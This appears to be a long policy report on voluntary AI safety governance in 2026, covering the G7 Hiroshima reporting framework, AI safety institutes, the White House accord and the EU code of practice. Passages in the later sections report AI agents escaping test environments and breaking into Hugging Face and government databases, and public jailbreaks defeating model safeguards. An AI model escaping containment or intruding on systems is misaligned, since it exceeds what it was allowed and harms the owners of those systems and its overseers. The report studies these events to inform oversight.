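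Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and another is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. None of the headings mentions a test, a threshold or a deadline. The notes beneath them are more specific. For example, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts. The document also acknowledges "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

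It is unclear whether any company signed the Dumfries House Principles, so "supporters" is a safer term than "signatories" for the companies involved. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays a report that no company formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". The official announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from these companies as contributors and names no signatories.

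Thesis9 notes that no body monitors whether companies follow the principles, and Ditchley states that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Campaigners could still quote the principles against a company that, for instance, stopped letting users appeal to a human, but they would have to discover and prove the change themselves.

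## International reporting and government testing: the Hiroshima Process and the AI safety institutes

No outside body was responsible for checking the Seoul commitments, and each company described its work in its own way. Governments have tried to fix both problems without passing laws. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, invites organisations to answer the same set of questions about how they manage AI risks. Several governments have also set up institutes to do their own testing of models.

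### A questionnaire that nobody marks

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and published a code of conduct that October. The code asks developers of advanced AI to look for risks throughout a system's life, reduce them, and tell the public what the system can and cannot do. At first nobody monitored whether companies followed it. In 2024 the G7, then under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find a way to monitor compliance, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025.

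Participating organisations fill in a questionnaire on seven subjects. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists them as risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication (ways to show where an image or text came from), safety research, and advancing human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full and encourages organisations to update them every year.

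The OECD does not review or verify organisations' reports. It lists the organisations under a Hiroshima "brand", but warns that the listing neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the code. This provides much weaker assurance than the environmental standard ISO 14001, which involves yearly outside audits. A customer who reads a Hiroshima report learns what a company is willing to claim in public. That has some value, because a former employee or a journalist could expose a false claim, but nobody is responsible for checking.

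### Who reported

Thirteen companies promised to take part when the framework opened, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All of them appear to have filed a report by the end of 2025, though Amazon did not file until October. Twelve other organisations also filed, bringing the first year's total to 25. By 19 November 2026, another 35 reports had come in for the second year.

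| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Other countries | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The increase came entirely from French organisations, without which the total would have been 25 in both years. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched a second version of the framework in Paris in May 2026. Japan, which started the process, supplied the most reports in the first year. Companies seem to respond when their own government is promoting the scheme. Japan's AI law also relies mainly on cooperation, so Japanese companies may be used to such requests.

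Italy does not fit this pattern. The G7 arranged the monitoring under Italy's presidency, but no Italian organisation has reported. The framework was not yet open to reports that year, so the Italian government had less to promote. No British organisation has reported either, although Britain is a G7 member and its government has been one of the most active on AI testing.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 filed again in 2026. Of the nine that did not, three had filed only in October or November 2025 and so were barely late. The other six, including SoftBank, had gone a year without an update.

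The second version was meant to attract smaller organisations. It is simpler, and it asks different questions of companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI, much as Wang and colleagues had recommended for the White House pledges. The OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Only 20 of them had reported by late November, and Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those that had not.

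The first group of companies kept its promise much better, probably because its members were large and had staff to write such documents. The later list included many start-ups, for which a long questionnaire is a bigger burden. They also had little to lose by being late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and missing the suggested date of 1 September only meant exclusion from its next analysis.

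A rising total is weak evidence that the companies with the most dangerous models are reporting. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google reported in both years, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not reported. Cohere was the only well-known model developer among the 2026 newcomers, which also included the Paris transport operator RATP and a marketplace for freelancers. A private school in South Korea has reported twice. These organisations may have good reasons to describe how they use AI, but their reports are no substitute for one from Meta.

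### What the reports showed, and what companies gained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. It found that organisations identified and evaluated risks in very different ways. Many described red-teaming, or adversarial testing (OECD, 2025), and some used AI tools to study how their models behave. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices.

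The OECD also saw a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" in the reports. Reports from twenty volunteers are weak evidence of such a shift, because organisations with little to show could decline to report. The analysis is more useful as a collection of methods that other organisations might copy.

The first reports were hard to compare, although comparison was supposed to be one of the framework's main benefits. If one company describes how many hours its testers worked and another describes its principles, a reader cannot tell which of them tests more. Some organisations had marked questions "not applicable" because the subject fell outside their role. A study of the first round, summarised by the Mexican university research group Observatorio Global UDLAP, recommended more structured guidance and clearer examples for the open-ended questions.

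Organisations said the benefits were mostly internal. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions better internal skills and coordination, and UDLAP's summary adds clearer responsibilities. This is plausible, since whoever writes the report must first ask the security, legal and research teams what they do. But these are the views of organisations that chose to take part, and some of them have not taken part again.

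The external benefits of reporting are more doubtful. A report might reassure customers, but only if they know about the scheme, and UDLAP's summary describes awareness as limited. There is no sign yet that any large customer requires a Hiroshima report, the way car makers require ISO 14001 certificates. Leading developers may report mainly because it takes them little effort, since they can reuse material from their safety frameworks and please several governments at once. A company without such material would have to do far more work for no greater benefit.

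### Institutes that test

A government that wants to know more than companies are willing to report needs its own testers. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had given £100 million earlier that year. The United States announced one the same week and placed it within NIST, its standards agency. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024.

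Ten members launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members described themselves as technical organisations and hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

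The British and American institutes and their international network all dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change reported in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator.

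The UK government said the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably mattered too. At a summit in Paris in early 2025, Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", in the words of *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). A government with that aim can more easily support a network devoted to measurement than one devoted to safety. A focus on measurement also implies a weaker commitment, because an institute can measure a danger without advising anyone to act on it.

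### Access by consent

Britain's institute has no legal power to demand a model before its release, and the American one began without that power, so both depend on the developer's consent. At Bletchley, ten countries and the leading AI companies backed government testing before release in a non-binding agreement. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute pre-release access.

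In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out how it would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute would suggest safety improvements and work closely with its British counterpart, but it could not delay a release or require a company to act on its advice. The United States made another testing arrangement in August 2026.

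Britain and OpenAI promised closer technical cooperation with the institute in a July 2025 memorandum, which states that it is voluntary and not legally binding. Under an April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States, the two countries' institutes planned to share information and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

A developer has several reasons to agree to government testing. The government's testers may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the company's own staff are not allowed to know, and their work is free. Cooperation may also help the company win government contracts or persuade ministers that a law is unnecessary. But because the developer can refuse, it can also negotiate the terms. It can offer testers a few days instead of a few weeks, or withhold an early version with its safeguards switched off. An institute may also worry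 that if it publishes a harsh report, the developer won't let it test the next model.

The first joint test before a release shows how much governments can examine when a developer consents. The British and American institutes tested the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Publicly available jailbreaks got around most of the safeguards the American team tried. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published their results in November, so the public could not have used them to object before the release. The institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in a similar way that December.

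### What the joint exercises found

The network's own exercises had a different aim. They tested whether institutes in different countries could run the same evaluation and get comparable results.

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download this model, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was meant to rely on a given text. Small differences in method affected the results.

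The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt would record a success rate of 20%. Another that allows ten attempts and counts any success would record about 89%, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Both institutes would have tested the model correctly, but one government might call it safe and the other dangerous.

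Singapore led the second exercise, which compared two downloadable models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime and privacy, then had both people and another AI model judge the replies. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an institute that relied on it alone could have misjudged some results. A country whose main language is not English therefore has good reason to want its own tests, even if an American institute has already examined the model.

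The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on problems with the tests and drew few conclusions about the models, because methods for testing agents were still new. The United States had helped lead the first exercise but was not among the listed participants in the second or third.

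The network has since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes the work as ongoing. The members have agreed on more than they had in 2024, but they still have no standard test that all of them run on every new model.

### Why the institutes spread faster than their methods

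Emulation is the most convincing explanation for the institutes' quick spread. The network had ten members barely a year after Bletchley, before the British and American institutes had much to show, so other governments can't have been copying a proven success. The similar names also suggest imitation, and the summits gave ministers a date by which to announce something.

Governments also had other reasons to employ their own testers, such as the hope of influencing the methods used elsewhere, which is a mild form of competition. There is little sign of coercion, since no member made money or market access depend on having an institute. The rapid progress of chatbots might also have led some governments to hire testers even if Britain had done nothing. Ten members that acted within months of each other are too few to tell these explanations apart, but learning from results is the least likely.

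Joining was also fairly easy. The network admitted "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a member did not need a large laboratory. A similarly loose definition had made regulatory impact assessment easy to adopt.

A shared test method needs much more from each member. Someone has to build the test, which for biological weapons requires specialists whom both governments and companies want to hire, and someone has to pay for the computing power to run a large model thousands of times. Britain can do this on a scale that Kenya cannot. A method designed around Britain's resources may be useless to a smaller institute, and a cheaper method may miss what Britain most wants to find.

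Secrecy makes sharing harder still. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon is partly a guide to building one, so governments will share it only with close allies, if at all. Developers do not want their unreleased models shared among ten countries. Even harmless test questions lose their value once they are public, because a developer could train its next model on them.

The members also want to know different things. Singapore has focused on languages and everyday risks such as fraud, Britain has focused on security, and the American centre has "standards" and "innovation" in its name. If each institute spends its money on its own government's priorities, the common method will cover only what those priorities share.

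Institutes could overcome some of these difficulties by learning from each other if one method clearly worked better than the rest, but AI tests still lack the kind of evidence that supported smoking laws. No gatekeeper withholds money or access to models from an institute that uses its own method, so agreement depends on patience and goodwill.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

In September 2026, Finland and Norway proposed something closer to a gatekeeper. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission when it appeared on 21 September. Four days later, the number of countries had reached 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

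Under the call, companies would adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

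The text goes further than the Hiroshima code but still leaves much undecided. It calls testing mandatory but addresses that demand to companies, without asking any parliament to pass a law. The institution would convene governments after a model had become dangerous, but the call would not give it the power to stop the developer. The leaders also committed only to exploring the idea.

The call spread quickly, probably in large part because of recent events. It refers to AI systems that had escaped their tests and broken into real computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days after the call, Australia's prime minister, who had signed it, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).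 In that week's UN debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Much of this agreement could have come from leaders reacting separately to the same alarming news.

Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States all have experienced testers and belong to the institutes' network, but none was among the first signatories. Britain, France and Japan did sign a related text in Paris on 9 November, along with Finland, Norway, four other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

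In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they see a role in it for the institutes' network. They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. This would help with the problem the joint exercises revealed, but the commitment covers only "non-sensitive findings", which presumably leaves out most of what governments know about weapons.

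The passage on access is much more cautious than the Nordic call. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to change nothing. Their promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training, is firmer. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair, because the declaration sets no deadlines and names nobody to check the promises.

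### The American objection

The American government rejects international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back AI's benefits (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that he saw no grounds for pausing development or restricting it through new global bodies. He said countries should instead build their own ability to understand and use the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına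 karşı olduklarını belirtti*).

This last point has some merit. An international body would need the same scarce specialists as the national institutes, and it might have to settle for tests that every member could accept. But most countries have no leading developer. Their own testers, however skilled, cannot examine an American model before its release unless the company agrees or the American government shares what it knows.

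Despite this objection, a State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. China did not sign the Nordic call either, though its ambassador took the opposite position to Kratsios in the Security Council.

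Not all American companies have followed their government. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the Security Council to ask for international cooperation the day after Trump's speech, and both companies signed the Paris declaration in November. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it.

Other governments have continued to cooperate without the United States. Three days after the Paris declaration, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for common methods of evaluating AI risks, backed by independent oversight. These governments can agree on a method among themselves, but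 they will still need the consent of American companies to use it on most of the leading models before release.

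## The 2026 White House accord: a pledge with auditors and dates

The American government rejected international oversight while making its own voluntary arrangements with American developers. In June 2026 it planned pre-release tests of how well their models could hack. In September six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, among other steps.

### The June order and the August tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), describes it as a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. An anonymous blog post, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), adds that the review would take place up to 30 days before release and that the National Security Agency would write classified tests of hacking ability. The post also says the White House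 cancelled an earlier signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned Trump about where voluntary review could lead. A blog is weak evidence, but if this account is right, even a voluntary review may have seemed too close to regulation.

The order came before OpenAI's agents hacked the Hugging Face platform in July, so the breach cannot have prompted it. The breach was still recent when officials finalised the tests. They met the order's deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August the White House discussed the plan with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

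The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but it is harder to see why they should hide the rules, such as which models they review and what happens after a bad result.

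*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. They would struggle to prepare for a review whose terms only their larger rivals had seen. Warner and four other Democratic senators also complained that the standards were opaque. As long as the rules and results stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests have become routine or companies ignore them.

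### What the six companies signed

The accord of 29 September is public. Six technology leaders signed it with Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Elon Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the six agreed to it, but their companies did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

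Microsoft and Amazon have both signed other pledges, including the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul agreement. Microsoft also signed the Paris declaration six weeks after the lunch. Google, Meta and xAI signed the 2026 White House accord but not the Paris declaration.

Reports give the document two titles. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the text, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as does Stan. The reports describe the same signatories and the same four steps, so both titles refer to the same document.

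The accord's proper title is probably "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino and Stan both link to the copy that Trump posted, and the White House also called it "the Accord" in December. "Super Intelligence" also fits the timing, because Trump had just ordered the government to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

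Each company agreed to four steps:

- Internal controls will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
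- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The last three steps are common in banking and other regulated industries, but Stelling and colleagues had found that AI developers were slow to copy such governance practices from one another.

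### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. Trump said he would name about ten people to oversee it, and in early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

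On 3 December the force met all six companies, and the White House published deadlines that evening. Stan (2026) lists five deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may examine, and when the audit must finish |
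| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether all six companies use the same standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance | Whether the committee tells the public what it finds |

The dates are in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards, so the auditor may have to wait for them or start with its own criteria. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due. Because there is no date for the first audit, the committee might review the company's compliance using only what the company's staff had told it. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting, a weaker term than the White House used for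 the other deadlines.

The auditor's job is unclear too. In September the companies agreed that an auditor would assess whether their controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety". These could be different jobs, since assessing controls might involve checking whether an alarm goes off when a model leaves its test environment, while monitoring the model would involve checking whether it tries to leave. The December wording may just be a loose summary, but the contracts will have to specify what the auditor does.

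Four weeks is little time to find a qualified auditor, negotiate access to secret models and sign a contract. Some companies may already have had a firm in mind, or may extend an existing arrangement with outside testers. Either would let them meet the deadline without changing much.

### Why September

The summer's breaches clearly influenced the accord's text. In 2023 companies had promised to look for abilities that might help with a cyberattack, and the 2026 accord also covers a company's own model breaking into a system on its own. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents too. Nextgov reported that month that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange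 Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

Many of these breaches happened while companies were testing their models. A badly contained evaluation can cause the harm it was meant to predict, so asking developers for more evaluations would not have been enough.

Better internal reporting might have helped in at least one case. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pushed for faster testing. A team that reported directly to a board committee could have raised such a warning without going through those executives, but acting on it would still have depended on directors willing to slow the company down.

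Public concern also mattered. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump said the executives had also agreed to soften opposition to data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. The safety agreement fitted the same effort to make the industry less unpopular.

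The way the agreement was drafted helps explain its form, which fear of AI does not. Semafor and Politico, as Stan relates, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Huang gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text. The companies therefore had a large part in choosing what they would promise, which makes it less surprising that the accord contains no penalties and, at first, contained no dates.

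### The threat of a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to avoid stricter rules, and Congress had several proposals for such rules. In July Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill for federal oversight of frontier AI. The same month Warner's office announced the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a mandatory environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment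 on Capitol Hill*.

None of these bills was close to passing when the companies signed. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms. On the day of the accord, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill by then. If the companies were responding to a threat from Congress, they probably had the next Congress in mind.

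Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, failed on 29 September, the day of the signing. Warner asked his colleagues to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to an account from Warner's office in Belmore (2026), *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. His objection shows that he opposed passing the bill that way, not how the other 99 senators would have voted. There is no evidence that he objected because of the accord.

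This bill is easily confused with two others, Warner's own Secure AI Development Act from July and the AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" proposal by the Republican senator John Kennedy. Kennedy's bill failed in the same way about two weeks before the accord, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

The president was not threatening the companies with a law either. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Johnson, whose conversation with Zuckerberg had started the process, said technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.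 The accord gave both men an answer to voters who wanted the government to act.

Lawsuits were a more immediate threat. OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. An outside audit might help a company argue in court that it had been careful. But it could also document the company's failings, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the audit narrow and the results private.

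### Arguments over self-policing

Supporters can point out that the accord is already in place, while none of the federal laws that critics would prefer has been enacted. The signatories went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

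The signatories also allowed for later laws, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Starting with voluntary audits is a reasonable way to develop rules, because a few rounds would show legislators what an auditor can find out and what an audit costs. Some of China's binding AI rules also developed from voluntary work.

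However, the clause does not commit anyone to supporting such a law. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development or back calls for "guardrails". He called the accord "morally binding". A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

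Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for supporters to answer, because an auditor's warning does not remove the pressure to release a model before a rival does.

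The sponsors of state AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up, with independent verification of the agreement (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office). The White House accord provides for independent checks but contains no agreement on pace.

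Trump himself gave a reason to doubt the audits. According to Duball, he told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex. If so, the auditors will depend heavily on the companies' staff to explain what they are looking at.

### What changed since 2023

Nobody was responsible for monitoring the 2023 pledges. The new accord gives that job to an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, and a government task force meets the companies to discuss progress. The accord also sets dates, including a 1 January deadline for companies to have an auditor.

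Unlike the 2023 pledges, the accord also requires signatories to fix the problems they find. But they can decide how quickly, and they did not promise to hold back a model in the meantime. At least five of them had promised in Seoul to hold back models above their own risk limits.

The accord is weaker on publication than the 2023 pledges, which included public reports. None of its four steps requires a company to publish anything, although the signatories claim the steps will give the public confidence. The December deadlines add only the announcement of a roadmap. Customers cannot prefer a company with a good audit if they never see the result, so a company gains little by agreeing to a strict audit.

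The accord again uses vague wording, such as its promise of "robust" controls. It also gives all six companies the same duties, although Nvidia mainly makes chips and the others compete to build the most capable models. Wang and colleagues had recommended fitting pledges to each company's role.

Outside auditors are the biggest improvement, but the companies choose their own, an arrangement that also raised doubts about environmental certification. Car makers still required their suppliers to be certified, whereas no government agency or major customer has made an audit under the accord a condition of doing business.

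### Evidence to look for in 2027

Announcements in January will be easy to check but will provide little evidence of implementation. A company could name an auditor, describe a new team and report a board committee meeting, all without changing how it builds or releases models. Rugaber and colleagues note that some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Creating an internal audit team where none existed would therefore be better evidence than renaming an existing one.

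The terms of the auditor's contract would be more revealing. An auditor who can examine unreleased models, question staff without a manager present and publish a summary is in a much stronger position than one who reads documents the company has selected. It would also help to know whether the company can dismiss an auditor after a critical report.

The best evidence would be a problem that an auditor found and the company then fixed, especially if the fix required a sacrifice, such as delaying a release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so delays can happen without the accord, and researchers would need to know what caused each one. If all six first audits found no faults, the results would be hard to believe after the summer's breaches.

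Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so they can serve as a comparison group, which was missing in 2023 because researchers scored only companies that had signed. Researchers could record what all eight companies disclosed about audits and board oversight before September 2026, then check again at the end of 2027. If only the signatories improved, the accord would be a plausible cause. If all eight improved, lawsuits or fear of further breaches would be a better explanation. However, two companies make a very small comparison group, and Microsoft's Paris commitments could also affect its behavior.

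The number of breaches will be harder to interpret. The task force has told companies to report incidents, and better monitoring should uncover some they would have missed before. A company that reports more incidents in 2027 may have worse controls than its rivals, or it may be the only one monitoring properly.

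## Voluntary codes backed by law: the European Union, American states, South Korea and Japan

A company that breaks the White House accord faces no legal penalty. The European Union also offers AI developers a voluntary code, but backs it with a law that binds even developers who don't sign. California, New York, South Korea and Japan have passed AI laws with penalties that range from millions of dollars to none.

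### How the European code works

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Act presumes that a model is in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

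The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice adds the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models.

Signing the code is optional. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way.

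This design, like the British Treasury's rule on cost forecasts, makes one method easy and leaves the burden of proof on anyone who prefers another.

The code also covers internal governance, which most safety frameworks had neglected. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories with the most advanced models must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that risk management works. They must describe the arrangement in their frameworks and give the people involved enough money, staff and computing power.

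Outsiders may see little of this. The code generally requires companies to send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies generally have to publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code but had no published framework in June 2026, so it may have given the AI Office one privately.

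### Who signed, and their reasons

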